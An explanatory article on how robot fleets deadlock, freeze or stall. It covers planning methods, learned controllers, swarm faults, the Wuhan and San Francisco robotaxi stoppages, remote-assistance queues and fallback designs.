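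Another approach is to enforce the order of the planned moves but not their timing. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) uses an action dependency graph, a record of which moves must finish before which others can start. In the corridor, B's move onto square 4 depends on A's move into the bay, so B doesn't receive the command to move until A has reported that it is in the bay, however long that takes. If the original plan meets certain conditions, including a ban on following too closely, this keeps the robots safe under any delay that eventually ends.

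When robots must go in a fixed order, a late robot holds up every robot scheduled after it. At a crossing, a robot that is on time may have to wait for one that is still far away. *BTPG-max* (2025) looks for crossings where either robot can go first without causing a deadlock, and lets the robots use those crossings in whichever order they arrive.

### Parking places that never block a route

Some layouts make deadlock much easier to avoid. In *Complete Decentralized Method for On-Line Multi-Robot Trajectory Planning in Valid Infrastructures*, Čáp, Vokřínek and Kleiner (2015) studied robots that travel between fixed stations, such as factory workbenches. They call a layout valid if a robot parked at one station can never cut off the route between two others.

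If the robots are circular and the largest has radius r, every pair of stations needs a connecting path whose centre line stays at least r from any wall and at least 2r from the centre of every other station. The hospital robots in the earlier example are 0.7 metres wide, so r is 0.35 metres. If one parks against a corridor wall, another needs 0.7 metres to get past, so the corridor must be at least 1.4 metres wide. For a bed one metre wide to get past, the corridor would have to be at least 1.7 metres wide. The condition covers only robots, so a layout that meets it can still leave patients stuck.

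Čáp and colleagues prove that in a valid layout, every robot can complete every trip without a collision. The robots plan one at a time, and each new route has to avoid all the routes already in force. A robot can always find such a route because it can wait at its station, which the others' routes already avoid, until the other robots have all parked, and then drive around them.

This guarantees that the robot will arrive, but not how soon. In practice, robots seldom wait for all the others, and in the researchers' simulations, trips were up to 48% faster than with a popular method in which robots dodge one another as they meet. Planning time grows only with the square of the number of robots.

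The guarantee also requires robots to start at separate stations and travel only to stations, with no two heading for the same station at the same time. If a dispatcher sends a robot to wait somewhere else, such as near the lift, the proof no longer applies.

*Prioritized Planning Algorithms for Trajectory Coordination of Multiple Mobile Robots* (2014) gives a similar guarantee for planning in priority order and compares the stations to parking spaces beside a road. *Well-Connected Set and Its Application to Multi-Robot Path Planning* (Guo and Yu, 2024) shows that finding the largest set of non-blocking stations on a map is NP-complete, and gives a faster method that finds a set close to the largest. It is easier to check a proposed set, because the assessor can take each pair of stations, mark all the others as occupied, and see whether a route still connects the pair.

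### One-way aisles, reservations and backing up

Where the layout cannot rule out conflicts, the fleet needs traffic rules. Müller divides these into prevention, avoidance, and detection and recovery. For narrow warehouse aisles, prevention means making each aisle permanently one-way. Avoidance lets robots use an aisle in both directions, but only one at a time. Detection and recovery lets robots meet head-on, then makes one reverse or take another route.

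Before granting a request, a reservation system has to check that all the robots could still finish in some order afterward, as well as that the next stretch of floor is free. In the corridor, each square was free when a robot entered it, and the two robots still jammed. The Banker's algorithm, which Edsger Dijkstra designed for computers, performs this check by having each program declare the most it will ever need. Müller argues that it doesn't carry over directly to robots, which claim space as they move and have to get past each other physically. A simpler solution is to reserve the whole corridor for one robot, or each half of it up to the bay, though this leaves some usable floor empty.

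Müller reports simulations from 2020 that compared the three approaches over eight-hour shifts in six warehouse layouts with three to nine vehicles. No approach was best in every case, but one-way aisles performed worse than two-way aisles with some form of deadlock handling. Vehicles in one-way aisles never met head-on, but they had to drive further and wait longer. Avoidance generally delivered the most goods in busy warehouses.

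Detection and recovery worked well with fewer vehicles, and in one layout with long aisles it produced shorter waits than avoidance. However, it required resolving hundreds of deadlocks per shift, with an average detour of about 20 metres each. The extra driving mainly causes wear in a warehouse, but in a hospital corridor, a robot that keeps reversing would also be a nuisance to the people behind it.

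### Why cautious robots freeze

The methods described so far coordinate robots in advance or through shared rules. Robots can also react to one another as they move. Many do this with a control barrier function, a mathematical constraint on a robot's commands that keeps the robot inside a set of safe states.

For two robots, let d be the distance between their centres and D the smallest safe distance. A simple safety measure is h = d² − D², which is positive when the robots are far enough apart and zero when they are at the limit. The constraint is:

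dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The robots may approach each other, but they have to slow down as h gets smaller, so h never drops below zero.

If both robots stand still, the distance between them doesn't change, so dh/dt is zero. Since h is never negative in a safe state, −γh is zero or less, and the constraint dh/dt ≥ −γh holds. Two stationary robots can therefore satisfy the constraint indefinitely without reaching their goals.

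Suppose two robots meet head-on in the open, each with its destination directly behind the other. D is 1 metre, γ is 1 per second, and both would normally drive at 0.5 metres per second. If each approaches at speed v, then dh/dt is −4dv, so the constraint limits v to (d² − 1)/(4d).

| Distance between centres | Highest speed the constraint allows |
|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.67 m/s (no effect yet) |
| 2 m | 0.38 m/s |
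| 1.1 m | 0.05 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 |

The robots could pass each other by swerving, but such a controller typically chooses the permitted command closest to its original one, which was to drive straight ahead. Because the original command has no sideways part, the smallest change is to slow down, so the robots creep towards each other and stop.

*The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) shows mathematically that in a deadlock, the pull towards each robot's destination exactly balances the push that keeps the robots apart. The robots freeze at the edge of the safe set because the safety rule is working, and moving any closer would break it. An earlier paper by Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, found that the complexity of such an analysis grows roughly exponentially with the number of robots. Both papers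 also present methods that provably get robots out of a deadlock and on to their destinations.

Two robots that meet in open space may need only a small sideways nudge to pass each other, but at a doorway or crossing they have to take turns. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) detects a symmetric encounter by comparing the direction from one robot to the other with the direction of their relative motion. If the two directions nearly match, the robots are on course to meet, and one of them changes speed.

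The earlier two robots detect that they will meet at a crossing, the less they have to change speed. Suppose both are d metres from the crossing, moving at almost the same speed, and each is l metres long. To clear the crossing before the second robot arrives, the first must travel d + l in the time the second takes to travel d, so it must go faster by a factor of about 1 + l/d. If the robots are half a metre long, the first must go 25% faster when they are two metres away, and twice as fast when they are half a metre away.

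*LIVEPOINT* (2025) uses the same idea for robots that move through cluttered spaces without a central controller. Changing speed is a small intervention, but it helps only while the robots can still take turns. Once two robots have entered a one-lane corridor from opposite ends, one of them has to back out or find a passing bay.

### Robots that learn to coordinate

Designers can also use reinforcement learning to train robots to avoid deadlock. In his 2025 dissertation, Müller trained teams of four simulated robots with two standard algorithms, PPO and IMPALA. The robots learned together, but each then acted only on its own observations.

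He compared them with two planners. One was a version of A*, a classic route-finding method, that searched through the robots' combined moves. The other was conflict-based search, which plans a route for each robot separately, looks for conflicts, and replans the affected routes. He tested each method on 100 random sets of starting points and destinations per layout, with a one-minute limit per set. The table shows how often all four robots arrived.

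| Layout | A* variant | Conflict-based search | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse blocks | 100% | 83% | 96% | 90% |
| Warehouse with dead ends | 23% | 33% | 100% | 88% |
| Diagonal "fishbone" aisles | 44% | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| Production floor | 34% | 77% | 97% | 93% |

The learned controllers did far better where robots had little room to manoeuvre. On the open block layout, the A* variant was perfect and needed no training. When conflict-based search succeeded, its routes were usually shorter than PPO's. On the production floor, the median was 38 steps, against 44 for PPO. This comparison is a little unfair to PPO because it also solved many cases that conflict-based search did not.

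Given unlimited time, conflict-based search finds a solution whenever one exists, so many of its failures were probably timeouts. The one-minute limit did not include the learned controllers' training, which took millions of simulated steps. These results support learning over these two planners under this time limit, but they don't show that learning beats the best available planning software.

The learned controllers also transferred poorly to other layouts. Müller tested several versions on four layouts, including some not used in training. PPO succeeded in 34.3% of cases after training on the production floor alone, and in 57.9% after training on the fishbone layout as well. When he instead added small scenarios full of conflicts, its success rate was only 9.7%. He ran each kind of training only once, so the exact figures may be unreliable, but an operator who moves a few shelves should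 test the controller again.

Another experiment used industrial simulation software with one to four vehicles on single-lane tracks. A vehicle earned 1 point for a delivery and lost 1 point for a collision. It also lost 0.01 points per second for each of two workstations that was idle. In many training runs, the vehicles learned to avoid collisions by standing still, as the two cautious robots in the open had done. Standing still for a run of 1,000 seconds scored about −20 points, while the best settings in the final search averaged −16.9.

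### Robots from different suppliers

Robots that learn separately may never have had to deal with each other. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, compare this to a factory that buys robots from several suppliers. In one of their simulations, two robots start in separate rooms connected by a single opening, and each has a target in the other's room. The robots lose one point for every step and gain 50 points for reaching their target.

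Each robot learned the shortest route on its own. Because they started at the same distance from the opening, they arrived together and blocked each other until the run ended at 30 steps. Either robot would have passed an acceptance test alone, because the failure appeared only when both were on the floor.

The researchers fixed this by giving one robot an extra target to visit first whenever the two were equally far from the opening, so that it arrived later. Both robots then finished in 13 steps on average. For robots that planned their routes instead of learning them, the researchers changed the penalty for crossing different parts of the floor, which brought the average to 16.8 steps. Both fixes make the robots' journeys different, but they were tailored to one small map, and only six of the ten training runs for the learning robots succeeded. A site with many doorways needs a more general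 way for fleets to coordinate which robot goes first.

VDA 5050, a widely used communication standard from Germany's automotive and mechanical engineering associations, partly addresses the problem of robots blocking one another. In version 2, a central controller sends each vehicle a route made up of points and connecting segments. The vehicle may drive only the part that the controller has released, and it stops at the end of that part if no further release arrives. The controller can therefore hold back vehicles from different manufacturers in the same way.

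VDA 5050 makes the central controller responsible for detecting and resolving deadlocks, but it does not specify how, so two compliant sites can handle the one-lane corridor differently. The standard covers messages between a controller and its vehicles, but not negotiation between controllers. If two companies each run their own controller in the same building, compliance alone won't stop their robots from meeting head-on.

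Open-RMF is an open-source system for coordinating several fleets. Each fleet posts its planned routes to a shared schedule. When the software finds a conflict, the fleets propose alternative routes that make room for one another, and a separate component chooses among the proposals. How well this works depends on what each fleet's connection to the system allows. Some fleets accept new routes, some can only pause and resume, and others only report their positions. Open-RMF can't direct two fleets that only report their positions to give way to each other. People and hand-pushed beds don't post routes, so the site has to protect their access separately.

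For either system, a buyer should ask the integrator to demonstrate the corridor case with robots from both suppliers, including what happens when the connection between them drops.

### When more robots deliver less

Robots in a fleet can also obstruct one another without deadlocking. Each extra robot adds carrying capacity but makes the others wait longer at crossings and doors. If n robots each spend T minutes driving and W minutes waiting per trip, the fleet completes n/(T + W) trips per minute.

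Suppose each of six robots drives for 4 minutes and waits for 30 seconds per trip. Together they complete 80 trips an hour. Adding two robots increases that number only if the average wait stays below 2 minutes. If the wait rises to 2.5 minutes, the eight robots complete only about 74 trips an hour. They probably also obstruct bystanders more, since more robots are standing in the corridors.

In one simulated warehouse with one-way aisles, Müller found that the number of deliveries fell sharply once the fleet had more than about five to seven vehicles. With reservations, the warehouse could generally handle more vehicles and longer aisles before throughput dropped.

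Learned controllers also have limits. On the production floor, the PPO controller trained with four robots still worked well with eight, declined steeply beyond ten, and failed completely at eighteen. Conflict-based search failed completely at thirteen and the A* variant at eight. These results come from one small map, but they suggest testing a fleet at its planned maximum size and slightly above it, because a trial with fewer robots can miss such failures.

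### When one robot does not cooperate

All these methods make assumptions about how other robots behave, so a single robot that breaks down, ignores the rules or belongs to an unconnected fleet can invalidate their guarantees.

| Method | What it relies on | What one uncooperative robot can do |
|---|---|---|
| Action dependency graph | Every move eventually finishes | Hold up every robot whose next move depends on it, without limit |
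| Non-blocking stations | Every robot parks at a station | Stop between stations and close the only route |
| Reservations | Robots enter only with permission and leave afterwards | Enter without permission, or never give the space back |
| Control barrier function | The other robots also slow down or stop | Drive into a robot that is standing still |
| Learned coordination | The others behave much as they did in training | Create situations that the controller has never met |

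Standing still satisfied the barrier function's inequality only because both robots did it. If one robot stops and the other keeps coming, the distance between them still shrinks and h can fall below zero. The stationary robot might then have to retreat, which may be impossible in a narrow corridor. This failure of the barrier function is easy to miss because standing still seems safe.

Letting aisle reservations expire prevents a missing robot from reserving an aisle forever, but if the robot is still in the aisle, the system will send the next one in behind it. It is safer to release the aisle only after something independent of the robot, such as a sensor at the exit, confirms that it has left.

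The usual response to an uncooperative robot is to treat it as a wall and plan new routes around it. This works if another route exists. If the robot is blocking the only route, no planning method can restore access, and someone has to move it.

### Signs of deadlock that an operator can monitor

An operator who sees a stationary robot needs to know whether it is waiting its turn or stuck. The most useful thing to record is which robot or stretch of floor each stationary robot is waiting for, so that the operator's software can follow the chain. If A is waiting for B, B is waiting for C, and C is loading a trolley, the robots are in a queue that should clear by itself. If C is waiting for A, they are deadlocked, and waiting longer won't help. If C is neither waiting nor working, it has probably broken down.

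A circle in this record is strong evidence of deadlock when each robot has only one way forward, but weaker evidence when a robot could take another lift or aisle. *BTPG-max* notes that software that lets robots change their order at crossings can also produce harmless circles. The alarm therefore has to match the planning method.

Delays can give an earlier warning. *Should I Replan?* (2026) describes a version of the action dependency graph that records each move's expected and actual finish times and updates the expected times of all the moves that follow. One late robot may only be slow, but if several robots near the same doorway fall behind together and their expected arrival times keep slipping, the operator should check the doorway.

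An alarm for stationary robots will never detect livelock, because the robots keep moving. The operator can instead compare how far a robot has driven with how much closer it has come to its destination. In the corridor example, each robot drives four squares every four steps and ends up where it started. A robot that keeps returning to the same few places without finishing its task is probably in livelock.

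The system should alert staff only when a deadlock outlasts the fleet's automatic recovery, or at once if it blocks a route that people urgently need. In the simulated warehouse with hundreds of deadlocks per shift, an alert for each one would have gone off every few minutes, and staff would soon have ignored them. The operator should still log the other deadlocks by location, because an aisle that jams every afternoon probably needs a passing bay or a different traffic rule.

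## Robots that fail or stop in the way

A robot with dead motors can hold up a whole team, while one that has lost all power may hardly affect it. Winfield and Nembrini (2005) explained this difference in *Safety in Numbers*, using a swarm, which is a group of simple robots that react only to their neighbours and have no central controller. The robots had to move towards a beacon and surround it.

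Every robot regularly broadcast its identity and a list of its neighbours. When a robot lost contact with a neighbour, it turned round and headed back if too few of its other neighbours were still in contact with the lost robot. This rule kept the swarm together even though no robot knew its own position.

A robot whose motors have failed but whose radio still works holds the swarm near it, because its neighbours turn back whenever they start to lose contact with it. If a robot loses all power, it stops broadcasting, and the others drive round it as they would any obstacle.

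Winfield and Nembrini judged how each of six faults would affect five swarm behaviours. The table combines behaviours with the same results.

| Fault in one or a few robots | Staying together; keeping the radio network connected | Moving to the beacon | Avoiding obstacles; surrounding the beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | No effect | Anchors the swarm | Anchors the swarm |
| Radio | Robot wanders off | Robot wanders off | Robot wanders off |
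| Avoidance sensors | No effect | No effect | Robot may hit an obstacle or the beacon |
| Beacon sensor | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Control system (worst case) | Robot wanders off | Anchors the swarm | Anchors the swarm |
| Everything | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Anchoring occurs in 6 of the 30 combinations of fault and behaviour. Another 9 have minor effects, and 15 have none. These counts are based on judgement rather than measurement, and they apply when fewer than about 5% of the robots have failed.

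Extra robots usually make a team more reliable, because the others can carry on when one dies. Anchoring works the other way, since each extra robot is one more that could lose its motors. Let p₁ be the chance that a robot loses only its motors, p₆ the chance that it fails completely, and N the number of robots. Winfield and Nembrini estimated the swarm's reliability as:

R = (1 − p₁)^N − p₆^N

The first term is the chance that no robot has become an anchor, and the second is the chance that every robot is dead. If p₁ is 0.001 and p₆ is 0.1, reliability peaks at three or four robots. With 100 robots, it is about 90%, and almost all of the risk comes from anchors. The formula assumes that one working robot is enough, which is not true of this swarm, so it is unsuitable for choosing a team size. It is better evidence that designers should worry more about motor failures than about dead robots.

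### Ten real robots

Bjerknes and Winfield later tested the idea in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* by causing failures in a swarm of ten small wheeled robots, which stayed together using infrared light instead of radio. The researchers ran each case ten times and measured how long the swarm took to get clear of a failed robot.

| Failure | Mean time to get clear |
|---|---|
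| Baseline: a failed robot that did not slow the swarm | 328 s |
| One robot completely dead | 387 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s |
| One robot with only its motors dead | 879 s |
| Two robots with only their motors dead | 1,279 s (swarm reached the beacon in 6 of 10 runs) |

A robot that failed completely delayed the swarm by about a minute, while a robot whose motors alone failed delayed it by more than nine minutes. When the motors failed on two robots, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with them, even in successful runs.

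Larger swarms take longer to escape. The swarm's diameter grows with the square root of the number of robots, and its speed falls by the same factor. The swarm must travel half its diameter on average to get clear, so its escape time grows in proportion to the number of robots. Bjerknes and Winfield calculated about 88 seconds per robot from the 879 seconds for ten robots, so a swarm of 40 would need almost an hour.

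If each robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails, a figure from a two-year record of 13 robots, four or five robots in a swarm of 40 would fail during a single escape. The trials suggested that a swarm could cope with about 10% of its robots failing, which is four out of 40, so the estimated reliability of a swarm of 40 is only about 0.5, compared with 0.9 for a swarm of 20. If the robots ran for 24 hours between failures, a swarm of 70 could reach 0.9. All of the trials used ten robots, so the figures for larger swarms are extrapolations, and they were calculated as if every failure were the worst kind.

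Hospital and warehouse robots don't usually follow a rule to stay near one another, so a failed robot won't anchor the fleet in quite this way. But something similar can happen if a robot's motors fail while it keeps reporting by radio that it is working on its task. The other robots may wait for it to finish its move or leave its aisle. If it had gone silent, the controller might have planned around it. An operator can reduce this risk by checking that each robot's position is changing as its reports imply. In a doorway, it matters much less whether the radio still works, because a completely dead robot blocks the door too.

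Bjerknes and Winfield mention a swarm design in which working robots detect failed ones, grab them and remove them, but they warn that partial failures can be very hard to detect. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) presents a method for resolving gradual faults before they hinder the swarm. In almost all the cases tested, it performed at least as well as a method that reacts to faults. This is attractive to operators because a worn robot can drive itself to the workshop, so nobody has to clear it out of a corridor.

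### The freezing robot problem

A working robot can also stop when its planner rates every path as unsafe. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem in 2010. A robot moving among people must predict where each person will be, and the further ahead it predicts, the more places each person could be.

Suppose a robot 0.7 metres wide is in the 2.4-metre hospital corridor from the earlier example. A person half a metre wide is walking towards it close to one wall, which leaves 1.9 metres free. The person might drift sideways, so the planner widens the strip the robot must avoid by 0.3 metres for each second it predicts ahead. Four seconds ahead, the free strip is as wide as the robot. Five seconds ahead, it is only 0.4 metres wide, so the planner finds no way past the person.

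If only one person is in the corridor, the robot can wait until they have gone by. In a busy corridor, somebody is always five or more seconds away. If the planner requires a safe path along the whole corridor before the robot starts, the robot will never set off, and everyone will have to squeeze round it.

Trautman and Krause argued that in a dense enough crowd, a robot would freeze even if it could predict everyone's path exactly, as long as it treated those paths as fixed. They proposed predicting the movements of the robot and the people together, including how each adjusts to the other, because people normally make room for one another. But a robot that counts on people to step aside may push in front of someone who can't, such as a patient on crutches.

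A freezing robot can get stuck without a second robot, unlike the two cautious robots that crept towards each other in the open. An acceptance test should therefore run the robot in the narrowest corridor at the busiest hour.

### Robots on kerb ramps

A working robot can also obstruct people while it waits its turn. In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy street when she found a Starship delivery robot standing on the kerb ramp ahead of her. She wrote in an essay for CityLab that the lights changed while she was still in the road. The university paused its trial of the robots.

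Ackerman could only get up the kerb by the ramp, whereas a person on foot could have stepped up anywhere. Small wheeled robots also need the ramp to cross, so it is an obvious place for them to wait. In September 2025, a widely shared video from West Hollywood showed a delivery robot from another company, Serve Robotics, stopping in the path of a man on a mobility scooter. Two incidents aren't enough to tell how often this happens, but they are enough to justify a design rule.

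For planned waits, the robot's map should mark every ramp as a place to cross but never to stand, and the robot should wait beside the ramp. Faults are harder to handle because a robot programmed to stop wherever a fault occurs will sometimes stop on a ramp. If it can still move safely, it should move off the ramp before stopping.

### Three fleets that stopped

A shared fault stops the whole fleet when every robot responds to it by stopping. An automated vehicle that cannot continue enters a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. SAE, the engineering body whose definitions much of the industry uses, allows the vehicle to stop either in its lane or off the road. Stopping may be safest for one car, but a hundred cars stopping at once can close roads, as the percolation model of stopped traffic predicts.

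| | Wuhan, 31 March 2026 | San Francisco, 4 July 2026 | San Francisco, 20 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Baidu's Apollo Go | Waymo | Waymo |
| Trigger | "System failure" | Drained batteries in a traffic jam (reported) | Power cut that darkened traffic lights |
| Scale | At least 100 cars | No count published | Nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more |
| Duration | Nearly two hours for some passengers | Several hours to clear | At least three hours of alerts from the city |

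Police in Wuhan began receiving reports of stationary Apollo Go cars at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video cited by Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped. Police reported no injuries, although online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars.

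In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, a passenger named Lu Guanggu told Wang (2026) that his car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. A trip that should have taken about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. The doors opened, but the traffic outside was too heavy for him to get out, and customer service did not answer. The app showed the trip as active throughout, much like the broken swarm robot that keeps broadcasting.

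After about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's servers and that a fault in the driving software was less likely, but police had confirmed only a system failure and were still investigating its cause. The initial coverage includes no explanation or fix from Baidu. The Chinese authorities later suspended new permits for driverless cars.

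Lu said his car pulled off the main carriageway only after its emergency help system responded. If so, at least one car could still drive while it was blocking the road.

**San Francisco, July 2026.** BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026) reports that Waymo cars apparently ran out of charge in a traffic jam caused by crowds leaving the Fourth of July fireworks. Witnesses saw cars standing still for up to 20 minutes, some of them in crowded intersections. Waymo staff and the fire department took several hours to get in and clear them. The evidence for this stoppage is weaker because the article relies on news reports and social media posts, and gives neither a vehicle count nor an explanation from Waymo. It does not report any later fix.

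Witnesses could not have told how many cars had flat batteries, because a car that stands still for 20 minutes in a traffic jam may only be stuck in traffic. The jam came before the flat batteries, so they cannot have started it, but a car with a flat battery stays where it is when the traffic ahead moves off.

Operators can keep robotaxis from running out of charge in a traffic jam largely by calculating how much they need. A stationary robotaxi that uses 3 kilowatts to run its computers, sensors and air conditioning would last three hours on 9 kilowatt-hours. Before a big event, the operator could require each car to have enough charge for the longest plausible jam plus the drive back to the depot and, while the roads are still open, withdraw any car that falls below this level.

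In December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation in San Francisco cut off power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went out across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) blames the gridlock mainly on the size of the power cut and the number of dark signals, but acknowledges that the company's cars contributed. The cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they got past more than 7,000 of them on the Saturday of the power cut. But they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up.

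Signals began failing around midday, but the requests stayed close to their usual level until about 5 p.m. Some cars then waited at the edge of an intersection, and others stopped in the middle. At 5:46 p.m., the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine. The mayor sent more locations over the next three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

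Waymo robotaxis stalled in San Francisco during a December power outage. In January, Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company had not released a count. City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026). That figure counts stoppages rather than cars, and one car can stop several times. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) puts Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet at 800 to 1,000 cars.

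Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. Staff would need a record of which car each stationary car is waiting for, like the one described earlier for finding deadlocks.

Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that Waymo eventually directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. The company also promised better emergency procedures and an update to help the cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". Gioino reports that Waymo has since released a software update.

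This is the best explained of the three stoppages because the operator has described the mechanism. It is also the only one in which the cars could apparently still drive, sense and communicate, but were waiting for an answer.

### The queue for remote help

In remote assistance, people at a distance advise or authorise a robot that cannot decide how to proceed. This works well when requests are scattered but badly when many robots need help at once.

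Suppose 1,000 cars send help requests at the same moment, 70 people are on duty, and each request takes two minutes. Split among 70 people, the 2,000 minutes of work takes about 29 minutes, so the last cars wait about that long. The average wait for an answer is about 15 minutes, and each car may be blocking a lane while it waits.

The figure of 70 comes from Waymo, one of seven driverless-vehicle companies that Senator Edward Markey asked about remote assistance in February 2026. Waymo replied that it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at that time for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Its reply is published with those of other companies, beginning with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026).

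The 1,000 requests are an assumption, roughly the size of Waymo's San Francisco fleet. The two minutes are also an assumption, one that strongly affects the result and is probably far too long for an ordinary day. In its reply, Waymo gives the average time from request to answer as "a matter of seconds" and adds that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone responds.

| Time per request | Last of 1,000 cars gets an answer after | Requests that 70 staff can answer per minute |
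|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2.4 minutes | 420 |
| 30 seconds | 7 minutes | 140 |
| 2 minutes | 29 minutes | 35 |

During a power cut, though, the queue is longer because a dark, crowded intersection probably takes more time to assess than a usual request. Two other things lengthen it: Waymo's staff can handle only the types of request they are certified for, and some of the 70 would have been busy with cars in other cities.

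Cars may also ask for confirmation more than once. Suppose 1,000 cars each reach a dark traffic signal every five minutes and ask every time, making 200 requests a minute. A staff of 70 can easily keep up if each answer takes ten seconds, but if each takes 30 seconds, the queue starts growing by 60 cars a minute. The queue grows once answers take longer than 21 seconds, so near that point a slight slowdown, or somewhat more dark signals, can turn short waits into long ones. This could explain why the backlog appeared hours after the first signals failed, but Waymo has not published the figures needed to check.

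Outsiders cannot do this calculation for any of the seven companies, because all of them refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The report does give average one-way signal delays between car and staff, which range from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Such delays could matter when a car is moving, but they hardly matter when hundreds of other cars are ahead of it in the queue. A buyer or regulator should ask for the longest wait for help during the busiest hour.

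Hiring enough people for the worst hour would be expensive. To answer 1,000 two-minute requests within five minutes, an operator would need 400 people on duty. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. For example, one person could confirm that the traffic signals are out across a district, so that the cars there no longer send a request about each intersection.

An operator can also put fewer cars on the road. In its reply, Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. The operator has to do this early, because a car that has already stopped in an intersection still needs help after it is withdrawn from service.

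### Stopping, pulling over or carrying on

Stopping in the lane is the right response when a car's brakes, steering or view of the road can no longer be relied on. Changing lanes without reliable sensors could kill a cyclist, and a stop is the simplest manoeuvre to design and test. Stopping is much harder to defend when the car can still drive. The rear-end collisions and trapped passengers in Wuhan show that a stationary car in fast traffic isn't safe either.

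Pulling over clears the lane and gives passengers a safer place to get out, and Zhu recommends it for cars in Wuhan's situation. But the car needs working sensors and somewhere to go. An elevated road may have no hard shoulder, and in gridlock the car may be unable to reach the kerb. The nearest gap may also be a bus stop, a cycle lane or a wheelchair ramp. If a hundred cars pull over at once, they can fill the kerb on the only street to a hospital.

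The third option is to continue with reduced function, perhaps at lower speed and without remote help. This obstructs people least, and it suits cases like the dark signals, where the rule for human drivers is clear. The car may make a mistake that a remote worker would have caught, but remote workers can also make mistakes. Markey's office cites an official investigation into a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

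Several companies say their vehicles already have a fallback. According to Waymo, a car that loses contact with remote staff can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. That might not have helped in the power cut, when the cars still had contact but the answers were slow. Aurora describes a broader rule for its driverless trucks. If staff do not respond for any reason, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A fallback for slow answers needs a time limit, after which the vehicle acts without waiting for an answer.

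The best response therefore depends on what the robot has lost and what it can still do. The following division would suit most fleets, including indoor ones:

| What has gone wrong | What still works | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes, steering or most sensors | Very little | Stop at once, with a visible warning |
| One of several overlapping sensors | Slow driving | Move to the nearest place that blocks nobody |
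| The link to remote staff, or an answer that is overdue | Normal driving | Apply the standard rule if there is one, otherwise pull over |
| The battery is running low | Driving a limited distance | Leave for the depot before the reserve is gone |

In a hospital, a robot could pull over into a marked bay. The bays need to be close enough together for a robot to reach one at low speed, and there need to be enough of them for all the robots that might need one at the same time.

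### Keeping one fault from stopping every robot

Operators can limit how many cars share a fault by installing updates in stages. Suppose an update contains a fault that stops each car about once every 100 hours. If the operator installs it on 20 cars out of 1,000 and runs each for 20 hours, it should see about four stoppages, and the chance of seeing none is about 2% (e^−4). It can then withdraw the update before the other 980 cars receive it. The 20 cars should be in different places, so that they don't all stop on the same street.

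Staged updates are poor at catching faults that appear only in unusual conditions. Robots running a version that handles normal traffic well for a month may still send too many queries during a power cut, so the operator also has to simulate such events. Staging also doesn't protect against the failure of a server that every version depends on.

The fleet needs a backup that does not fail for the same reason as the main system. Suppose a robot has two network connections, each of which fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both connections fail on the same day once in a million days. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, such as a power cut at a mast that both networks use, the robot loses both about once in 10,000 days, roughly 100 times as often. Two SIM cards from different companies are therefore a poor backup if both use the same mast.

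Extra control rooms have a similar limitation. Waymo has remote assistance centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and if one fails, the others take over its work. This protects against a fire or a network fault at one centre, but not against a shortage of staff when the cars send more requests than all four centres can answer. The most independent fallback is usually on the robot itself: a stored map, a rule for what to do when no one answers, and enough battery to reach a safe place.

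Limits on fleet density reduce the harm when every other safeguard fails. Hector Castellanos, who drives for Uber and Lyft, told Axios that self-driving cars should make up no more than 5% of California's rideshare vehicles. A statewide limit would keep fleets smaller, but the remaining cars could still gather outside the same stadium. A limit on each street or neighbourhood would prevent blockages better, with the lowest limits around chokepoints such as bridges and hospital entrances.

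Local limits may make passengers wait longer for a car where demand is highest. An operator can reduce these waits by varying the limit with conditions. It might allow 20 cars near a station on a quiet afternoon but only five when a storm threatens the power supply, with the rest waiting in nearby car parks. A hospital could similarly allow one robot at a time in the corridor outside the emergency department, and none while staff are moving a critically ill patient.

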